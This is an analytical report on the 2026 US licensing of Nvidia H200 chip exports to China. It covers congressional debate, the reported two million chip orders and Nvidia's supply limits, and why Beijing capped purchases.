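Two days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on AI competition with China, much of which focused on enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the administration would pick the right customers, and pointed to a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Jim Costa, another Democrat, said the ban on military use "rings hollow" because China deliberately merges civilian and military technology. Matt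 Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the ban would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

Republicans at the hearing were divided. The chairman, Brian Mast, warned that China would overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell there freely, but answered Democrats by listing the rule's safeguards. Bill Huizenga welcomed the rule but said its value depended on the government's willingness to enforce it.

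Kratsios defended the policy before the House Science Committee the same day. He called the H200 "suboptimal", stressed that China would still not get Blackwell or the coming Rubin chips, and cited the 50% ceiling as proof that the administration was not "opening the floodgates". When the Democrat Bill Foster asked about nuclear weapon design and military logistics, Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do such work. His reply is a fair answer to the claim that the H200 would give China something wholly new, but it does not address how much more China could do with a large number of them. Kessler justified the policy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

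On 21 January, Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for his AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block individual licences by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. Meeks said the bill would also keep Blackwell chips from China for at least two years. He preferred an outright ban on H200 sales but accepted a bill that would delay them. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post criticising it for constraining the president. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but added, "I advise the opposite." Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports the exchange.

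Other lawmakers tried to use the rule itself to stop the sales. In late January, Moolenaar urged Lutnick to enforce the military-use certification rigorously "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports" to China, MeriTalk reported. In March, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Lutnick to pause all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and Southeast Asia. They cited a recent indictment involving the server maker Super Micro and argued that BIS could no longer rely on assurances from executives who stood to profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026).

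Lutnick replied to senators in April that the United States was not selling China its best chips "under any circumstance" (Washington Examiner, *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*). Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, asked in a letter of 5 May how many H200s the department had licensed, how many more it planned to license and how many had shipped (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that BIS had screened buyers and refused some purchase orders, but he still gave no number.

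## How many H200 chips did Chinese companies order, and could they have been supplied?

The figure of two million comes from a single Reuters story. It reported on 31 December 2025 that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. Two of the story's five unnamed sources gave these numbers. A third said Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more of the chips, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2026. The number of additional chips was unclear. Nvidia said only that it continuously manages its supply chain, and TSMC declined to comment.

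### What two million chips would cost

Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers around $27,000 a chip, the sources said, though the price would vary with the size of the order. Two million chips at that price come to about $54 billion. That seems plausible as a measure of what Chinese companies wanted, because two weeks earlier the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), had put Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion if nothing constrained it.

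The H200 was good value at that price. A module of eight would cost about 1.5 million yuan, compared with 1.2 million for a module of eight H20s when those were on sale, so buyers would pay 25% more for roughly six times the performance. TechInsights puts the difference at 13 times, but it compares the H200's speed with sparsity to the H20's speed without it. Smuggled or resold H200 modules were going for more than 1.75 million yuan on the grey market.

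ByteDance's budget gives a rough check on the total. The South China Morning Post reported, also on 31 December, that the company planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed H200 sales, or about $14 billion by the conversion in The Decoder's *Nvidia plans H200 production ramp at TSMC*. If ByteDance spent all of it on H200s, it could buy about 520,000, a quarter of the reported orders. But it had spent roughly 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025, when it could not lawfully import the H200, so much of the 2026 budget was presumably for other chips or for data centres abroad. The 15 billion yuan increase would buy only about 80,000 H200s.

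### Stock, new production and the US ceiling

Nvidia had 700,000 units in stock, about a third of what Chinese companies had ordered. Around 100,000 of the units in stock were GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with Nvidia's own general-purpose processor. Nvidia planned to offer both H200s and GH200s to Chinese customers.

The first delivery would have been much smaller. Reuters reported on 22 December that Nvidia would send 5,000 to 10,000 modules from stock before the Lunar New Year (The Standard ran the story as *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid February*). That is 40,000 to 80,000 chips, or at most 4% of the two million. One source said the whole plan depended on government approval.

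TSMC would have had to make the other 1.3 million chips within nine months of starting in the second quarter. It makes the H200 on its 4-nanometre process, which was in heavy demand for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to TrendForce, which follows the chip industry. Google and others were also competing for TSMC's advanced capacity. Nvidia told Reuters that licensed sales to China would have "no impact" on its ability to supply American customers. It could easily keep that promise while selling chips it already had in stock, but making another million would have made that harder.

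Washington's 50% cap, which came two weeks after the Reuters story, meant that Nvidia could fill the Chinese orders only if it had shipped four million H200s to American customers. At $27,000 each, those would be worth $108 billion, more than the $89 billion that Nvidia's entire data-centre business took in during the quarter to July 2026, according to the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia had been selling the H200 for longer than a quarter, so the comparison does not rule out four million, but it makes that total look unlikely for a chip that Blackwell had already replaced at the top of the range. To send China just the 700,000 in stock, Nvidia would have needed to ship 1.4 million to US customers.

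In March, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that US officials had also discussed a tighter limit, a cap on each company's purchases that would count AMD's comparable chip as well. Reuters's *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips* reported that the US ended up licensing about ten Chinese buyers. Ten buyers at 75,000 each would have taken 750,000 chips, close to what Nvidia had in stock in December.

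So Nvidia could probably have supplied several hundred thousand H200s in 2026, but almost certainly not two million.

### What counted as an order

When Reuters published its story, Washington had not issued a licence and Beijing had not approved any purchase. An "order" could have been a signed contract, a request for a quantity, or a place in a queue.

The 22 December story suggests that most of the two million chips were not under contract. One of its sources said that Nvidia would open orders for the new production capacity in the second quarter of 2026. If that was still the plan nine days later, Nvidia was not yet taking formal orders for anything beyond its stock, and at least 1.3 million of the chips must have been "ordered" only informally.

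Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, evidently did not regard whatever Chinese companies had submitted by December as purchase orders either. At CES in early January he was still waiting to see purchase orders, as SiliconANGLE (2026) later reported. On 17 March he told reporters, "We have received purchase orders from many customers." In January, The Information also used the term "purchase plans" for what Beijing had asked companies to suspend.

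The best evidence for firm commitments is the Reuters report of 8 January that Nvidia wanted full payment upfront, with no cancellations, refunds or changes of configuration. The report, which The Standard ran as *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*, cited two people briefed on the matter. One said that a customer could in special circumstances offer commercial insurance or assets as collateral instead of cash. Nvidia had sometimes accepted a deposit for earlier chips. Under the stricter terms, a customer would bear the loss if Beijing refused to let the chips in.

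An Nvidia spokesperson denied this on 13 January, saying that the company did not ask for money upfront and would never charge customers for chips they did not get, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia fires back at rumors it will require upfront payment from clients*. The promise about undelivered chips would still allow advance payments that Nvidia refunds if it cannot deliver, but the denial of upfront payment rules those out. Nvidia may have dropped the terms after the story appeared, or the server makers that stand between Nvidia and the final buyers may have demanded the money. Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026), which carries Reuters' own report of the denial, also repeats the sources' account and does not withdraw it.

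Even if Reuters reported the terms correctly, they are very unlikely to have applied to all two million chips. Customers would have had to pay $54 billion for chips that neither government had cleared, and ByteDance's entire Nvidia budget for the year was about $14 billion.

### Why buyers ask for more than they need

A buyer who expects a shortage has a reason to order more than it needs. Suppose two companies each need 100,000 chips and the supplier has only 100,000 in total, which it divides in proportion to orders. If both order what they need, each gets 50,000. If one orders 300,000 instead, it gets 75,000 and the other gets 25,000. If the other responds by ordering 300,000 too, each gets 50,000 again, but orders now total 600,000 chips when the companies need only 200,000.

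The H200 chips Nvidia had in stock in December would have filled 35% of the reported orders. If Nvidia had divided them in proportion to order size, a company would have had to order about 286,000 chips to get 100,000.

*Bullwhip Effect on SC* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) lists "rationing and shortage gaming", in which customers inflate their orders because they expect supply to be rationed, as one of four causes of the bullwhip effect, the tendency of swings in orders to grow further up a supply chain. *Supply Chain Networks* (Sanabria, 2026) models this gaming across a network of suppliers and finds that inflated orders change who gets deliveries but do not reduce the total delivered. Inflated orders can also spread a shortage, because a company that overstates its needs orders more from all its suppliers, including those with spare capacity. Those suppliers may then have to ration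 customers who had nothing to do with the original shortage. If Nvidia had passed orders for the full two million chips on to its own suppliers, the makers of its memory and circuit boards could have had to ration their other customers too.

The dispute over prepayment matters because companies have less reason to pad their orders if they must pay up front. At $27,000 a chip, full payment for 286,000 chips would cost $7.7 billion, so a company that wanted only 100,000 would hesitate to order that many. If Nvidia's denial is accurate, over-ordering cost little, and the two million figure is a less reliable measure of how many chips companies wanted.

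Nobody has shown that Chinese companies padded their orders, and Nvidia has not said how it would have shared out its stock. But other reports give much lower numbers. The Financial Times reported in mid-January that Nvidia had expected more than one million orders from China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* (2026), though Reuters could not verify this. That is half of what customers had reportedly asked for, so Nvidia may already have been discounting their requests. Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 if Beijing agreed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims*. Later in January, Beijing reportedly approved more than 400,000 for those two and Tencent together.

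In July The Information reported that Beijing might allow fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) quotes the report as saying this was "less than half what the companies requested early this year". If the limit was just under 200,000, the companies had requested around 400,000 or more. They made these requests at the start of the year, within weeks of the Reuters story, so the figure does not show a fall in demand between December and July.

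The table converts these quantities into money and into the US shipments that the 50% cap would require.

| H200 chips for China | What the number counts | Value at $27,000 each | US shipments required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 2,000,000 | Orders reported in December | $54 billion | 4,000,000 |
| More than 1,000,000 | Orders Nvidia expected, reported in January | $27 billion | 2,000,000 |
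| 700,000 | Nvidia's stock in December, including GH200s | $18.9 billion | 1,400,000 |
| More than 400,000 | Approvals for three companies, reported in January | $10.8 billion | 800,000 |
| Fewer than 200,000 | Total that Beijing was considering in July | $5.4 billion | 400,000 |

The two million figure covers all Chinese technology companies, while the July story named only Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. But Reuters' sources said the big internet companies had placed most of the December orders, so smaller companies' orders can't easily account for such a wide gap.

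A simpler explanation is that the companies had different incentives when dealing with Nvidia and with Chinese officials. Nvidia had too few chips, so buyers had reason to ask it for a lot. Chinese officials wanted to know why each buyer could not use domestic chips, and a huge request would have been harder to defend. If so, the companies may have inflated their requests to Nvidia, trimmed their requests to Beijing, or both, and their real needs would lie somewhere between. Large orders could also have helped the companies lobby. A market observer quoted in a mid-December Reuters story on LexisNexis said cloud companies were "aggressively placing large orders" while pressing the government to relax its restrictions.

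Real demand for the H200 was high, at least by the autumn. A Chinese university's procurement result of 21 October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), compared with about 187,500 yuan a chip at the December module price. This comparison exaggerates the rise, because a university buying two cards will pay more per card than ByteDance buying thousands. But EconoTimes also reports that mainland quotes for an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year.

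### What became of the extra production

A supplier that builds for inflated orders can lose a lot of money. In 2001, the network-equipment maker Cisco wrote off more than $2.5 billion of inventory because retailers had ordered more than they needed (Goncalves 2002, *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*).

Nvidia had already been left with unsold stock of the H20, a chip it had designed for China alone. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for those chips and for parts it had promised to buy, less than the $5.5 billion that press reports often give. The US government later allowed H20 sales to China again, but in November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", blaming geopolitics and Chinese competition (Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025)). The H200 was less risky in one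 respect, because Nvidia could sell spare H200s elsewhere.

Huang said at CES in early January that H200s were already "flowing through the line", according to Fortune's *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (2026). After Chinese customs blocked the chip later that month, suppliers including makers of printed circuit boards for the chips paused work, according to Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report based on two sources. The board makers' pause did not mean that TSMC had also stopped.

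In early March the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had ended H200 production for China and moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of hardware (Reuters' *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*). According to Asia Times, Nvidia did not want to keep waiting on two governments when it had more certain customers for other products. The H200 production lines cannot simply have switched to Rubin chips, because TSMC makes those on a newer 3-nanometre process. The capacity may have been for later steps that both products need, such as packaging the chip with its memory.

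On 17 March Huang said that Nvidia had licences for many Chinese customers and was "restarting our manufacturing", which more or less confirms that production had stopped. He added that the outlook had changed in the past couple of weeks, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026) reported. Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026) noted that Nvidia had still not delivered any of the chips.

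Nvidia has not said how many H200s it made after that, and by August it had little reason to make many. Kress told investors that H200 sales to China were lowering the company's profit margins, that memory prices had risen more than expected, and that Nvidia expected supply to limit its growth at least until the end of its 2028 financial year. Nvidia left China out of its forecasts.

In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. So a lack of supply was not what kept the chips out of China in the end. At the December price, they were worth about $16 billion. Nvidia had about the same number of H200s in stock the previous December, excluding GH200s. The chips in Hong Kong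 could be largely that stock, though no source says so, and some may have come from the restarted production.

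## Why would Beijing limit chips that its own companies want?

Chinese officials have never explained in public why they limited purchases of the H200. On 9 December 2025, the day after Trump's announcement, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China would let companies buy the chip. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied only that China favoured "mutually beneficial cooperation" with the United States.

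Geopolitechs relayed the closest thing to an official rationale that same month in *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, citing unnamed people. They said purchases must not undermine China's long-term goal of technological self-sufficiency, and that officials would treat any imports as a temporary way to ease a shortage of chips for training. Officials planned to communicate their decision through "window guidance", a Chinese term for informal instructions. Other accounts of Beijing's motives are inferred from state media, American officials' remarks, and the form of the restrictions.

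### Customers for Chinese chipmakers

The most common explanation is that Beijing wanted to keep customers for domestic chipmakers. This is the infant-industry argument. A new producer usually cannot match an established one, but it can improve if someone buys its products in the meantime. Chip sales pay for the next design. Customers also find faults, and their engineers write and repair the software that makes a chip useful. *Beijing’s H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, warned that the H200 could squeeze Cambricon and Moore Threads just as they were gaining ground.

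Beijing was already protecting these chipmakers before Trump offered the H200. In November 2025, FDD (2025) described a new Chinese rule that barred state-funded data centres less than 30% complete from acquiring foreign chips. The industry ministry also put AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon on its list of approved suppliers for the first time, as Agarwal reported in *China turns to domestic AI chips*, citing the Financial Times. Both measures directed state buyers to domestic chips but left private technology companies free to choose.

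American officials give the same explanation. After Trump met Xi in May 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said China saw the American technology industry as a threat to its plan to make advanced chips at home, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit*. Trump told reporters that Beijing "chose not to" approve purchases because "they want to develop their own", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. Both men had just come from talks with the Chinese side, so their accounts carry some weight, but blaming Beijing also drew attention away from Washington's own conditions. White House official David Sacks had reached the same conclusion in December from a news article he had read that day, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

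The chipmakers may not have needed this protection, because demand for their products already exceeded supply. A semiconductor consultant quoted by Geopolitechs estimated in December that Cambricon had shipped 70,000 to 80,000 chips in 2025 and would ship about 150,000 in 2026, while Chinese cloud companies needed at least four million. The consultant therefore expected the H200 to do little harm to domestic chips in the short term. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is back* that by November 2026 buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

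The same consultant's figures suggest that the chipmakers lacked cloud customers that used domestic chips as their main choice. Huawei had shipped far more chips than Cambricon, but it relied heavily on a government programme to replace foreign technology. ByteDance's engineers would probably do more to improve Huawei's software than engineers at a state data centre that had no alternative. If so, Beijing had reason to limit Nvidia's sales even while Huawei was selling every chip it could make.

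### CUDA and the cost of switching

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. AI labs have built their models, training tools and daily routines around it, so moving to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes a lot of engineering work. One researcher estimated that moving an established operation to Huawei's Ascend chips could add at least 50% to a project's time and cost, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), a summary of a South China Morning Post article.

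Suppose a lab can train a model for $100 million on Nvidia chips. By that estimate, the same project would cost at least $150 million on Ascend. Part of the extra cost is for rewriting software. The lab would not have to repeat all of that work for its next model, and other labs could reuse some of it. But each lab would rather someone else went first, and none has to switch while it can still buy from Nvidia. A limit on imports pushes them all to start switching at about the same time.

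People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview in July 2025 warning that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in customers and urging China to build its own developer tools. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's review of Chinese commentary on the H200 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the interview. Commentary in a party newspaper is good evidence of which arguments are acceptable in Beijing, but it does not show which of them led to the policy.

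Some Chinese buyers think the danger is exaggerated. A representative of a cloud company told Caixin that China had once imported all its computers and eventually made its own. The representative expected companies to buy both Nvidia and domestic chips. But that company wanted the H200, and would not itself suffer the consequences if Chinese software fell further behind.

Beijing did not need a strict quota to get some of this effect. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, says the general uncertainty was helping Chinese chipmakers. A company that cannot count on its next Nvidia delivery has to start adapting its software to Chinese chips.

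### The fear of another cut-off

Washington blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again within months. In December the state newspaper Economic Daily argued that temporarily loosening the rules could not repair the trust that such reversals had destroyed, according to Wang and Delach. Xiang Ligang, a prominent technology commentator, said the United States could approve sales one day and ban them the next. Hu Xijin, another well-known commentator, called the H200 offer a "strategy in plain sight" to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips and weaken China's drive to make its own.

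American officials had given reason for this suspicion. When H20 sales resumed in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on US technology, as Meng, Xu-Pan and Wang (2025) noted in *Beware of the US "chip card"*, a China Daily commentary.

Fear of losing supply was reasonable, but it does not by itself explain a limit on purchases. Installed chips keep working after an export ban, so a government worried only about supply could just as well have told companies to buy every H200 they could get. In November, after Nvidia had stopped shipping, Chen Jing, a vice-president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, estimated that the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another six to twelve months (Global Times, *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*,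 2026).

Chinese companies also kept renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that rented chips supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to Kok and colleagues. Washington can interrupt this supply more easily than it can disable chips already in China, and did restrict it in November 2026. If Beijing had cared most about being cut off, it should have preferred H200s in Shanghai to rented chips in Malaysia. Dependence makes more sense as a motive if Beijing is worried about software, because a company that keeps building on Nvidia's CUDA software will need Nvidia's next chip too.

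### Security objections

Security is the only concern the Chinese government has acted on openly. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, but officials made no similar public accusation against the H200. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* cites a May 2026 Reuters report that Beijing was worried about hidden vulnerabilities in H200s because the chips had to pass through US territory on their way to China.

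If Washington could make Nvidia build a backdoor into its chips, it would not need this detour. But the detour adds a different risk, that someone could tamper with finished chips while they are in American hands. Members of the US Congress gave Beijing more cause for concern in March 2026, when they proposed the Chip Security Act. According to AI Central, the bill would put tracking technology directly into exported chips.

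Chinese state media objected to the American terms more generally. A January 2026 Global Times commentary, which a Shanghai government website republished as *US' conditional sales of H200 AI chips mirror China’s technological self-reliance*, listed the outside testing, the end-user checks, the quantity limit and the 25% share. It called the policy discriminatory because Washington did not impose such terms on other trading partners. But it described the sales as a significant easing of US policy and did not tell companies to refuse the chips.

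Security concerns explain who could not buy the H200 better than they explain how many chips other buyers could get. Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told China Daily that he expected the risks to affect some types of institution more than others (Ma 2025, *Analysts*). That fits Bloomberg's January report that Beijing would bar state bodies from buying the chip but let private companies buy it. It fits less well with the following week's severe instructions, which went to private technology companies.

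By October 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had also been buying Nvidia's RTX Pro workstation processors for simpler work, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). If Beijing feared backdoors in Nvidia chips generally, it should have blocked these purchases too, though a fear limited to tampering in the United States might not have covered them.

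### Stopping a rush to buy

Beijing ordered the pause reported on 7 January to prevent stockpiling, according to The Information. Officials had little time to act because Nvidia hoped to start shipping from stock within weeks. A limit would have had much less effect if companies had already imported most of that stock.

This is a good explanation for the timing of the pause, but it doesn't explain why Beijing wanted a limit in the first place. It also doesn't explain delays after officials had decided which companies could buy. Beijing reportedly approved the first purchases in late January, yet by mid-May no H200s had shipped to the ten or so Chinese companies that Washington had cleared.

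### Bargaining with Washington

Beijing could also have been withholding approvals to win US concessions, such as access to Blackwell chips or an easing of other controls. Each side had recently used its exports as leverage. Caixin called Washington's H200 decision a continuation of the "rare earths for chips" exchange, in which China allowed exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the chip controls as a "negotiating chip" in trade talks in 2025.

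Fu Fangjian, a finance professor at Singapore Management University, linked Nvidia's restart of H200 production in March 2026 to trade talks in Paris, according to SMU. Fu thought China hoped to buy Blackwell chips but had little prospect of getting them soon.

Chris McGuire argued in January that Beijing saw Washington as desperate to sell, but the US government stood to make only a modest amount. At $27,000 a chip, its 25% share of revenue from the roughly 400,000 H200s that Beijing approved that month would have been about $2.7 billion. Nvidia had much more to gain, and Beijing may have seen Nvidia's lobbying as its leverage.

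The May summit was the obvious place to make such a deal, but Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls there. Trump said the H200 did come up and that "something could happen on that". Both could be right if the two sides discussed Chinese purchases but not American rules. In July Beijing prepared to let a few companies buy the H200, although Washington still had not cleared Blackwell for China. Diplomacy may have affected when Beijing relaxed or tightened its limits, but there is no sign that Beijing got anything in return for relaxing them.

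### What AI companies stood to lose

The H200 limits affected companies already short of computing power, especially for training. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese chip, performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. A lab could make up for slower chips by using more of them, if it could get them, but as Chen pointed out, it would also have to keep them all working together reliably for months. DeepSeek reportedly tried to use Chinese chips in 2025 and failed, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*.

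The H200, by contrast, needed almost no adaptation. An analyst at a chip-design firm wrote on a personal blog that large technology companies could use it right away because much of the existing code in China and abroad was written for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

Chinese labs have since made progress with domestic hardware. In June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) listed five models trained on Chinese chips and reported that more labs were trying to move earlier phases of training onto those chips. But in July, Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). In December, Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI company MiniMax, scored its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to *China's AI shifts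 to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026).

Xiang disputed that there was a shortage. He said in December 2025 that China had managed without the H20 and that some of its computing centres were underused. He may have been right about those centres, but spare capacity on weak chips is little help to a lab that needs ten thousand fast chips in one place. Companies also kept signing contracts for computing power abroad, which they would not have done if they had enough at home.

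This shortage was a problem for the government too, because Beijing wants China to be a global leader in AI as well as self-sufficient in chips. Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, called the decision to let big technology companies buy the H200 a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions. She expected Beijing to keep balancing the two goals as long as Washington allowed sales.

### Why a limited number is a natural compromise

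The first H200s a country imports are worth more than later ones. A government that admits only a few can steer them to labs training the most advanced models, the work for which Chinese chips are the poorest substitute. If it admits a million, many will be used to answer users' questions, which Chinese chips can often do. A small quota therefore gives China much of the benefit of the H200 while taking few customers from domestic chipmakers.

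The reported purchases were about the right size for this. ByteDance and Tencent each bought around 10,000 H200s through August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*, which summarises an essay by Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. That is enough for a large training run, but it could serve only a small share of the users of a company as large as ByteDance.

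Inference is easier than training to move to domestic chips because a company can move one service at a time. If a service runs badly on Huawei hardware, the company can switch it back, whereas a fault during a training run can hold up thousands of chips. In June 2026 Huawei and China Mobile's unit in Hubei province tested an Ascend-based inference system on a live telecom network. They designed the system for long inputs, which need fast memory, one of the H200's strengths. Chen said Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could already handle many inference tasks.

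Smith concludes that China obtains Nvidia chips mainly for training and largely reserves its home market for Huawei chips and inference. He wants Washington to close China's remaining routes to Nvidia chips, and his case is stronger if Beijing badly needs them, but the Chinese sources broadly agree with him. In *Game-changer?*, a South China Morning Post article (Feng, 2026), analysts said the July approvals were probably a "middle-ground solution" to relieve the training bottleneck while domestic chipmakers caught up. In December, the unnamed people had also described imports as temporary relief for training.

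Beijing could instead have allowed unlimited purchases for training and none for inference, but that would be hard to police because a company could switch its H200s from one to the other at any time. Officials can count chips at the border much more easily than they can check how companies use them.

### The motive that best fits January and the summer

Protecting domestic chipmakers and the software built around their products best explains the limits in both periods. In January, officials told companies to buy the H200 only when necessary. In July, they asked companies to explain why they needed it when they could buy a Chinese chip. These tests are nearly the same, and the July one makes little sense unless officials want companies to buy from domestic suppliers whenever possible. A purchase ratio, which officials discussed in December and January, would serve the same aim. It would not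 prevent tampering, and it would be an odd way to pressure Washington.

The fear of a cut-off is hard to separate from this motive, since both lead to the goal of self-sufficiency. That fear probably explains why Beijing was willing to give up so much for that goal.

So the shortage of training chips explains much of the difference between the two periods. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told Feng that Beijing might allow imports because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. This doesn't fully explain why January's instructions were so harsh. Officials may also have wanted to prevent a rush of orders, or to have something to offer before Trump's visit.

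Officials may also have disagreed among themselves. Smith describes a government under pressure from both Huawei, which wants American chips kept out, and AI companies, which urgently need them. He notes that Beijing has repeatedly blocked and then allowed Nvidia imports since mid-2025. If he is right, some of these changes may reflect which side had more influence at the time. Chinese chipmakers' interests seem to have counted for more by early November 2026, when Beijing was still refusing to admit most of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong even though its AI companies were rushing to find computing power abroad.

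## How does a purchase cap work, and how does it differ from a ban?

A ban on the H200 would stop all imports. A purchase cap lets some chips in, but fewer than companies want, so somebody has to decide who gets them. The two can look alike for months, as they did while H200s were held up in Hong Kong.

### The instruments compared

Reports have described five ways for Beijing to hold back imports. It could use several at once, because they do different jobs.

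| Instrument | Who decides | What the buyer must show | How companies can get round it | Effect on Chinese chipmakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National volume limit | The central government sets the total | Nothing, unless officials also screen buyers | Import early, buy other Nvidia chips or rent computing abroad | They know how much of the market is left for them |
| Company-by-company approval | Ministries and the state planning agency (NDRC) | How many chips it needs, and why Chinese ones will not do | Exaggerate the need, or get approval for training and use the chips for inference | They keep customers whose work their chips can handle |
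| Purchase ratio | Officials set the ratio and the company chooses the quantity | Proof that it bought domestic chips | Buy cheap domestic chips and leave them idle | They get sales even if their chips are poor |
| Customs block | Customs | Nothing, because no explanation gets the chip in | Smuggle chips, or buy or rent from someone who already has them | They get the whole legal market |
| Informal guidance | Whichever officials call the meeting | That the purchase is "necessary", or whatever else officials ask | Read the instruction generously, or buy through a less visible company | They gain if companies are cautious |

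A national limit requires a way to allocate the chips. Beijing could auction the right to import, admit chips until the total runs out, or choose the buyers, and reports suggest it is choosing them. *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a story on the Hong Kong finance site now財經, cites an August Financial Times report that Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had told Chinese customers they could order H200 products again, but that purchases needed the NDRC's approval.

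Officials can also attach conditions to an approval. The same story says officials told companies they could ship H200s to Hong Kong and use them there, because Beijing wanted to keep the chips out of the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers. Hong Kong has too few data centres and too little spare power to take many of them. A separate proposal would have barred the H200 from sensitive industries such as finance and energy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed*.

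A customs block requires the least judgement to enforce, since an officer only has to recognise the chip, but some chips still get through. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that three people told Reuters small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Reuters also reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutions buying restricted Nvidia chips, or renting time on them, from domestic suppliers.

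Limiting purchases of a single model also encourages companies to buy a different one. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards by October, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. That is more than twice the value of the H200s in Hong Kong at the price Nvidia planned in December 2025. Limiting only the H200 was not enough to direct that money to Huawei, if that was Beijing's aim.

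Informal guidance is a way to impose the other limits, since officials can announce a ratio, a quota or a complete stop in a meeting.

### What a cap does to the price

The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. Suppose Nvidia will sell China any number of H200s at 190,000 yuan each, and Chinese companies would buy 500,000 at that price. Some companies need the chips much more than others, so suppose total purchases would fall by one chip for every yuan added to the price. At 290,000 yuan, companies would buy 400,000.

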